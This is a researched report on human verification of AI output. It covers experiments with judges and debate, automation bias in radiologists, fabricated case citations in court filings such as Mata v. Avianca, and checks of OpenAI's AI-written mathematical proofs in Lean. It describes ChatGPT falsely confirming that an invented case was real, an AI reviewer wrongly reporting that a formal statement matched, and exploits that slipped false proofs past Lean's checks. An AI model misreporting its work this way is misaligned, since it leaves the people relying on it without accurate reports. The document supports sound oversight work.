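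Several judges can do better than one if they vote. In the 2026 experiment, groups that took a majority vote after a debate were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and giving confident judges more weight raised that to 65.3 per cent. Discussion before the vote did not help. In the groups that held one, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. An organisation would do better to collect its verifiers' opinions separately than to call a meeting, and would also save time.

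A judge's confidence after a debate also gives some indication of whether the judgment is right. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgments made with less than 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94 per cent of those. In the 2026 experiment, judgments that met a cut-off of 85 per cent confidence were 75 per cent accurate, but they made up only 28 per cent of the total, so the rest would need checking in another way.

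Human judging is slow. A verifier with 300 minutes a day could judge about 297 claims from AI explanations, 118 from search passages, or 27 from debates. Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model would remove that limit, but Carro and colleagues found inconsistent results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production.

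### Verifiers with expertise

The participants in the experiments on debate and on factual claims were not experts in the subjects they judged. Most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine, where experts usually work with a suggestion from an AI rather than a debate.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7 per cent with correct suggestions and 19.8 per cent with wrong ones. Accuracy was 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

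Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong one more than half the time. All of them were trained to read mammograms unaided. They failed because of automation bias, even though they would pass a test of competence, so a legal requirement that overseers be competent can only partly prevent such failures.

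Other medical studies have similar results but don't establish how much seniority helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis task in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with incorrect AI advice than with none. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer to the AI more when its output is harder to check independently. This deference is a problem because organisations most need experts for the conclusions that are hardest to check.

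Correct AI advice seems to help people more when they have less expertise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from AI models improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not of specialists in blood diseases. Biased AI answers greatly reduced the gain. By contrast, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in how much intermediate and senior doctors benefited. That study included 42 doctors, none of them junior, and may have been too small to detect a difference.

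Experts may not make good use of an AI system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and took 519 seconds per case, while the others scored 74 per cent and took 565 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies, covering a broader range of tasks, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

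An expert's main advantage in verifying an AI's answer is probably being able to compare it with their own. The workers who read Wikipedia passages without seeing ChatGPT's verdict had a weaker form of this advantage. If that is right, experts should record their own answer before they see the AI's, at least when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences. This takes more time, and it is impossible when the expert could not have reached an answer without the AI.

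### Short tasks and open questions

Most of these tasks take a few minutes and have one correct answer, whereas a verifier in a ministry or a research group may have days, colleagues and a library, and may face a question that nobody has settled. The time limits could make people seem worse at checking than they are. The passages in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues run to about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature instead of one short story.

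When a question is open, people may not have a fixed idea of what a correct answer is. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their participants judged an agent's work by subjective criteria that changed as they went. If the criteria change during verification, researchers have no fixed standard for measuring an error rate.

The experiments also contain far more errors than many real systems produce. The single advisers were wrong half the time, whereas company filings contradicted fewer than 2 per cent of the claims in the AI-written investment memos. If 20 of 1,000 claims were wrong and people responded to explanations as they did to ChatGPT's, they would catch 7 errors and wrongly reject about 127 correct claims. In practice they would probably learn to reject fewer claims, and would then catch fewer errors too.

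Researchers use questions with known answers because they can't count false acceptances without knowing which answers are false. On an open question they can measure only whether people approve, and in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while correctness did not. Known answers are also less artificial than they sound. For the reading questions, several people working without a time limit had agreed on the correct answer. The experiment therefore measured how far hurried judgment falls short of careful judgment, and an organisation with too many claims to check has to choose between the two.

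That reply works for questions that careful people can settle with enough time, but less well for questions they can't, where the experiments offer only indirect evidence. People who were wrong about facts they could have looked up are unlikely to do better when there is nothing to look up, but nobody has measured the difference.

Researchers can make an experiment more like real work by planting known errors in a task the verifiers already do, as Dratsch and colleagues did when they had radiologists read mammograms. An organisation could do the same by slipping a few false claims into its own reports before they are checked and counting how many its verifiers approve. The result would apply to its own staff and documents, but only to the kinds of error it planted.

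## Court filings that cite cases which do not exist

Unlike researchers in an experiment, nobody in a lawsuit knows at the start which answers are wrong, but the other side has a strong reason to look for errors. Lawyers in countries such as the United States and Britain support their arguments with earlier court decisions, which a judge may be bound to follow. Each citation gives the place where a decision is published, so 925 F.3d 1339 means page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. An AI system can easily produce a plausible case name and citation for a decision that no court made.

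### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

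According to Judge Kevin Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz turned to ChatGPT because his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, and he assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue his position, then repeatedly asked for supporting cases. ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had checked the style and grammar but had not read any of the cited cases.

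In a reply on 15 March, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. The court also searched without success, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. He got an extra week by falsely claiming to be on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was away. He then filed copies or excerpts of eight decisions, which Schwartz had put together and six of which ChatGPT had invented.

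One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over a man's death, turned into a different man's complaint that the airline had denied him boarding, and ended without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and found that reading the opening passages would have been enough to see the problem. Schwartz had searched for the full decision and could not find it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the reply that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. He gave the court conflicting accounts of how he had interpreted that reply.

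On 25 May, after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished, the lawyers admitted what had happened. In June Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, because LoDuca had signed without any inquiry and Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

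Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had confessed soon after Avianca's reply. Two rules on penalties also favour a lawyer who corrects an error quickly. Under the law that bound Castel, a judge who raises penalties on his own initiative must find bad faith, so an honest mistake is not enough. When the opposing side asks for the penalty, a lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

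### What the count of cases measures

Castel described the submission of fake cases as unprecedented. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions about such filings from around the world. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 in about May 2025. According to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor that took its figures from the database, the total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, with 1,492 of the latter from the United States. The database grew by about five entries a day between those two dates, up from just under four a day over the previous year.

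These figures can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, including the accurate ones. The database also misses errors that nobody noticed and errors that the parties fixed before a judge wrote about them. Charlotin includes a decision when the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He says he also makes a judgment call on some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

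The total could therefore grow even if AI systems were becoming more accurate, because more people use them. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Stanford study of the complaints that open lawsuits. It estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance in Santa Clara County, California, rose from about 5 per cent in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Such estimates depend heavily on the detector's settings. Changing one detector's threshold moved the flagged share of a sample from roughly 10 to roughly 98 per cent. But if use really grew sixfold, it could explain much of the growth in the database. More alert opponents and judges could explain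 some of the rest.

### Invented, misquoted and misstated cases

Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The effort needed to find an error depends heavily on its type.

| Error | Example from the *Mata* papers | How a verifier can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which no court decided | Look up the citation |
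| False quotation | Words about the Montreal Convention attributed to *El Al v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court case that does not contain them | Search the opinion for the words |
| Misstated case | *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch*, a real case offered as authority on bankruptcy, which it does not discuss in that sense | Read the opinion |

Anyone can look up a citation in moments, without legal training. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free lookup page, and its software for developers can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. The lookup has to compare names as well as numbers. The volume and page number given for *Varghese* belong to a real case, *J.D. v. Azar*, so a program that only checked whether the page existed would have passed it.

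A failed lookup strongly suggests that a case is fake but doesn't quite prove it, because no collection of cases is complete. Schwartz told himself that *Varghese* might be unpublished or hard to access. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided the case settled the question by confirming that it was not genuine. Software still reduces the work, because people need to investigate only the few citations it can't match.

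Checking the name, number and court does not catch a misstated case, because all three are correct. As Hicks notes, catching one takes "a careful read" of the opinion. Real cases can also stop being good law when a higher court overturns them. Commercial services called citators track this, and the Free Law Project is building a free one.

Correcting a filing can turn one kind of error into another. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over the payment of legal fees, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on 22 January 2026 after using generative AI to revise it. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false descriptions of the law. The next day, the plaintiffs' side filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the false statements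 but kept the statements.

That made the errors harder to find, since an exact-word search can expose a false quotation but not a false summary. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that a company's managers usually have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. The plaintiffs' lawyer defended the brief by insisting that the authorities "are real", but the complaint was that he had misdescribed them.

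Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports that lawyers for an American advocacy group tried to correct a brief containing fake cases by replacing it with one that contained more of them.

AI can also invent evidence. To catch this, a verifier needs the trial record, because a database of court decisions won't expose it. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer and held him in contempt over a brief with false testimony from invented witnesses.

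### Who pays for the checking

Schwartz produced his cases with a handful of short prompts. Avianca's lawyers had to look for them and write a reply, the court repeated the search, and another court's clerk had to check its records. Castel then held a hearing and wrote a 34-page opinion. The $5,000 penalty may have deterred other lawyers, but it went to the court, and Avianca's lawyers did not ask for their fees, so the people who had done the checking were not repaid.

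After finding the original errors in *Leiske*, the defendants' lawyers had to check the corrected brief too. They listed the remaining errors, along with similar problems in an earlier set of the plaintiffs' papers. The plaintiffs' lawyer then complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage". Will rejected this, because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations. She had decided the underlying dispute in the plaintiffs' favour on 2 February, but in July she was still ordering affidavits about how the brief had been written.

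Clients can lose the most from these filings. In March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out the husband's brief in a divorce case, *Prososki v. Regan*, and dismissed his appeal because of non-existent and inaccurate citations and quotations. Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks state rules, counts 57 defective citations in the brief and reports that the court suspended his lawyer in April.

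Litigation is unusual in that a paid opponent reads each filing and gains by finding its faults. In most of the cases that come to light, this has worked to some extent, but it depends on the opponent having the money and skill to check. An opponent without a lawyer may have neither, which leaves only the judge to catch the error. If the judge misses it too, an invented case can end up in a ruling, where later lawyers may find it and reasonably trust it. According to Brinsa, a New York state senator introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make it misconduct for judges to rely knowingly or recklessly on material fabricated authority or on materially false descriptions of real decisions.

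Invented cases can spread even among people who know they are fake. The lawyers defending Schwartz's firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, though they caught the mistake themselves. Castel also worried that a future litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

### Lawyers, litigants and prosecutors

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to October 2025, in which lawyers were responsible for the filing. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40 per cent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, but Westlaw's AI products appeared in six and LexisNexis's in three, so buying a specialist tool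 had not prevented the problem.

Pfefferkorn's figures fit the idea that small practices lack the time, staff and database access to check properly. In *Mata*, for example, the firm's database subscription did not cover what Schwartz needed. But the figures can't show that small firms make more errors per filing, because the analysis does not compare small firms' share of the errors with their share of court work. Large firms may also catch more of their errors internally, where no judge would write about them.

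People representing themselves accounted for another 160 American cases in the same download, more than the lawyers did. They often have no legal training and no paid database, and many turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer. They can look up a citation, but they may not be able to judge whether an opinion supports an argument. Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025) summarises a Delaware case in which a man representing himself told the court that he had confirmed all his citations. Some were invented, and others were real cases that did not support his points. He may have believed that he had checked them, perhaps after only asking a chatbot or finding a case with the right name.

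A professional title does not guarantee a better check. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported in November that a senior prosecutor in England's Crown Prosecution Service had relied on a non-existent case in a written decision to continue prosecuting a child. The decision cited the case three times, as *R v J* from 2024. The prosecutor later explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real case from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the legal principles she had drawn from it.

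The court did not explain how *R v J* got into the decision. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) cites a Guardian report that an AI-generated search summary may have supplied it. The Crown Prosecution Service had admitted in July to putting AI-hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge to the prosecution's decision because they found that the principles, whatever their source, were not wrong in law. Someone with enough legal knowledge can sometimes test a statement directly in this way, even when its citation is worthless. But here two senior judges had to do checking that the prosecutor should have done before signing.

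Familiarity with AI did not protect the lawyer in *Leiske* either. According to Brinsa, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He did not verify the cited cases himself before filing, although he had the knowledge and database access to do so and the authority to stop the brief.

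### What the duty to verify requires

Under Rule 11 in American federal courts and in Delaware's Court of Chancery, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata*, Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law, and courts now often quote him. A lawyer can read a case carefully, reach a debatable interpretation and still comply, but it is hard to call an inquiry reasonable if the lawyer has not opened the case.

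The duty continues after filing. A lawyer who learns that a citation is false and leaves it in place is treated as arguing for it again, which is why leaving the citations in place for weeks after Avianca's reply did so much damage to Schwartz and LoDuca. Will added that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

Firms may be able to escape that responsibility. Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly liable for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Brinsa reports that in *Leiske*, the firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Will accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and ordered the lawyer alone to pay $2,500. The ruling gives firms a reason to adopt good policies, but less reason to check whether their lawyers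 follow them.

Some courts have written the duty into more specific rules. Under a 2026 change to Florida's court rules, filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Software can largely test the first requirement. The second is less clear, because a citation can have the right name, volume and page but accompany a false description of the case. Since December 2024, the federal district court in Nebraska has required a certificate with each brief stating either that nobody used generative AI or that a person verified the text.

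A certificate of that kind depends on lawyers knowing, and admitting, where their text came from. A duty that applies to every filing is easier to enforce, as *State v. Smith* (Nebraska Supreme Court, 4 December 2026) shows. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a lawyer's brief in that criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write the section that cited them.

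The court never established the source of the citations and did not need to. It removed them and the arguments attached to them, referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. A rule that applied only to AI-assisted text would have required the court to investigate how she wrote the brief. Although the court had not found that generative AI was involved, a public tracker of AI incidents listed it as the system involved in the case.

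Instead of filing unchecked work, lawyers who find checking too burdensome can cite fewer cases, ask for more time, pay for a database or pass the matter to someone who knows the field. Schwartz's side had already obtained a month's extension, and he knew he could read reported decisions on free websites.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

If lawyers must verify everything an AI system gives them, they may gain little by using it. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, calls this the *verification-value paradox*. He argues that the faster AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to check its output by hand to meet their duties of honesty to the court, so the net benefit is often negligible.

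Automatic citation checkers help, but they save less time than it seems, because someone still has to read the cases. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, each of which takes 2 minutes to look up by hand and 30 minutes to read. Checking them all takes 640 minutes. A program that did every lookup instantly would save 40 of those minutes, or about 6 per cent, and leave ten hours of reading.

A lawyer who works without AI also has to read cases, so whether AI saves time depends on how much of the reading is extra. Suppose a lawyer new to a subject spends 6 hours finding 20 suitable cases, 10 hours reading them and 8 hours writing. If an AI system cuts the finding and writing to 2 hours in total, the whole job falls from 24 hours to 12, even though the lawyer still reads every case.

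A specialist might already know 15 of the 20 cases needed. Working alone, the specialist would spend perhaps 2 hours finding the other five, 2.5 hours reading them and 8 hours writing, or 12.5 hours in total. If the AI system chooses 20 unfamiliar cases instead, the specialist needs the same 12 hours as the newcomer and saves only half an hour. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for experts and weakest for people working outside their field, who are also the least able to tell when a case has been misdescribed.

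A second reply is to use AI more narrowly. The specialist could choose the 15 familiar cases, ask the AI system only to draft from them, and then compare the draft with the opinions. A lawyer could also ask for likely counterarguments, or for a summary of a client's documents to help decide which to read, without putting any of the output in a filing. A mistake in that output wastes some effort but doesn't mislead a judge.

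In *Leiske*, the lawyer used AI to help draft and condense his arguments, which sounds safer than asking it to find cases, but the brief still ended up with invented citations and false descriptions. He did not recheck the citations after his colleagues reviewed them. Any rewriting by AI can change how a brief describes a case, so the final check has to come after the last edit.

More accurate tools would reduce the work of replacing bad citations. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they search real legal documents before answering. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, if errors were independent. The study tested systems from 2024, so its rates are weak evidence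 about current ones. But even with more accurate tools, lawyers would still have to read the cited cases as long as they can't tell in advance which answers are wrong.

A newer test suggests that the remaining errors are shifting towards those that take the most work to find. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on briefs written by AI models, some of which could search the Free Law Project's collection as they worked. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points that their client did not need to give up. A citator can catch the first kind of error, but the other two can occur even when every citation is valid, and only a lawyer who knows the client's case would notice them.

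## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts and what people still had to check

The programming language Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas no program can confirm that a legal argument is sound. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers at once, some of them with proofs in Lean, and mathematicians had to work out how much people still had to check.

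### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems to GitHub, a website for sharing code. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the results. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company reported progress on roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

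Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result used an average of roughly three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. If each of the 372 problems counts as one result, the total is about 1,100 hours, not counting failed attempts.

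Some of the results are major. One shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Another settles whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That second proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers from the same release, so anyone checking it by reading has to read all three.

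OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A day after releasing the manuscripts, the company withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, which would probably have exposed the error because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before it.

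By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider this normal for research at the frontier. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs among 722 manuscripts is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found in the first four days. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that in an earlier OpenAI exercise called First Proof, the company initially thought one attempt was likely to be correct, then changed its assessment after experts and others criticised it.

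#### How much of it Lean had checked

Published figures for the share with Lean code differ, mostly because people counted different things. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. In some of these, the code covers only part of the argument. Leech and colleagues give 42 per cent, but they count only results with a complete Lean certificate. That is about 156 results if the percentage refers to the 372 problems.

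Two other counts are close to that one. The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) write in *The Industrialization of Noise* that Lean had verified 162 of the papers, and Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *MechAlign* that they found Lean projects for 173 manuscripts. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean code as it became available, which may explain some of the difference. Forty-five per cent would be an overestimate of the share of papers with verified main theorems.

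### How Lean checks a proof

To use Lean, a mathematician or an AI system first writes the theorem as a formal statement, using definitions that Lean can process, and then writes the proof, usually as a series of commands. Lean expands these commands into a complete logical derivation, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or a theorem already proved. Many projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked carefully.

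Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal statement needs a definition of "even", such as *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The proof takes *m* = *j* + *j* and *n* = *k* + *k*, and rearranges their sum as (*j* + *k*) + (*j* + *k*). The kernel confirms that the rules of arithmetic allow this rearrangement.

Now suppose someone mistakenly defined "even" as *n* = *k* + *k* + *k*. The same kind of proof would still work, because the sum of two multiples of three is also a multiple of three. The kernel would accept it, and the theorem would still be called "the sum of two even numbers is even". The logic would be valid, but the theorem would be about multiples of three instead of even numbers.

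According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, meaning code written to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and recommends stricter checks for them.

Buzzard's post turns these concerns into four questions to ask about any Lean project, especially one that an AI system wrote.

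| Buzzard's question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? | Someone who understands the mathematics and can read Lean |
| Does the code compile? | A computer with enough memory |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Software that compares the proof with the statement and lists its axioms |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Other kernels, written independently |

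### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0. Setting *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the Lean statement is false.

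Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, but it would reject any attempted proof, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the Lean version covered only exponents divisible by 4, for example, it would state a case that Fermat himself could prove. The proof would compile, and only a person who read the statement would see that most of the theorem was missing.

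The October release had a milder problem. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38, or 13 per cent, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed it did, and suspects that the company published before some of the Lean work was complete. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main result in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but it isn't the whole conjecture.

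Shen and colleagues found a subtler gap in a manuscript whose main theorem is that a two-dimensional shape, built from points, edges and triangles, exists with certain unusual properties. The Lean statement leaves out the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional, so a higher-dimensional shape could satisfy it. The omission isn't visible in the top line of the Lean theorem, which contains only the name "MainStatement". A reader has to look up that name, then the definitions it uses, and then the definitions those use. Shen and colleagues wrote software that follows these links automatically, which reduced the number of declarations to read from 4,550 to 24.

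OpenAI's notes had disclosed the omission, but a review by OpenAI's Astra model, which had access to all the project's files, focused on details of the proof and reported that the statement matched. Shen and colleagues used AI-assisted review to screen 201 theorems from the 173 projects, but they leave any mismatch it flags for human experts to judge.

Buzzard describes one Lean version of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions. Another company, Axiom, used its AI system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

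He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense because, if one group on the list were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing, the theorem would be false, and nobody could prove it. The argument is weaker for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, such as a definition that lets extra groups onto the list.

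### What a computer can answer

Compiling the code can require machines that few verifiers have. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard, who had the knowledge to check the work, to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code can in theory delete files, but the computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

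Whether a file compiles also depends on the version of Lean. In *The Footprint Moved*, the operators of the website Artificial Wasteland asked Buzzard's questions about 26 of their own Lean files, which an AI model had written. Two no longer compiled under the newest release, although the mathematics had not changed. Every kernel they tried accepted all 26 files, but in 13 places the website's text claimed more than the files proved.

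Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap to fill later, and an author can also add axioms, including one that assumes the result. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which normally reveals both. But DeMillo and Lipton cite a technical report from May 2026 on attacks that got false axioms and unverified code past Lean's auditing commands. The Lean manual therefore recommends a separate program called Comparator for proofs that might be malicious. Comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly the statement the verifier intends, as long as the verifier has written that statement correctly.

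Bugs in the kernel are the most alarming possibility, and one caused a public embarrassment in July 2026. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes how Ramana Kumar produced a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong and had exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Paulson, who has worked on proof checkers for decades, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel.

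Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in the software, including the kernel. Since October, Lean has come with four more kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. AI models wrote one of the four, under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that it is logically consistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Errors could still get through, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof and the software that runs the new kernel could have bugs. De Moura therefore describes another version in a different programming language, which is unlikely to share those bugs.

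For DeMillo and Lipton, the bugs show that a proof checked by software depends on layers of other software that people must simply trust. They worry that one undetected flaw in a shared library could let false theorems through, and that other proofs would then build on them. This risk is real, but recovering from it takes much less human work than recovering from an error in an influential paper, where people have to reread everything that relied on it. After Lean's developers fix a kernel bug, computers can recheck every stored proof without a human reader, and any proof that depended on the bug should fail.

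In November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically applied his questions to many of OpenAI's papers. He added that he had no reason to expect failures.

### A short text that needs an expert

Computers can handle three of the four questions, which leaves people to check the formal statement and its definitions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much reading this takes. They used an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), which had the statements and proofs in separate files.

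The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1, so a person had to read only about a quarter of one per cent of the code. The statement for one contested result is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

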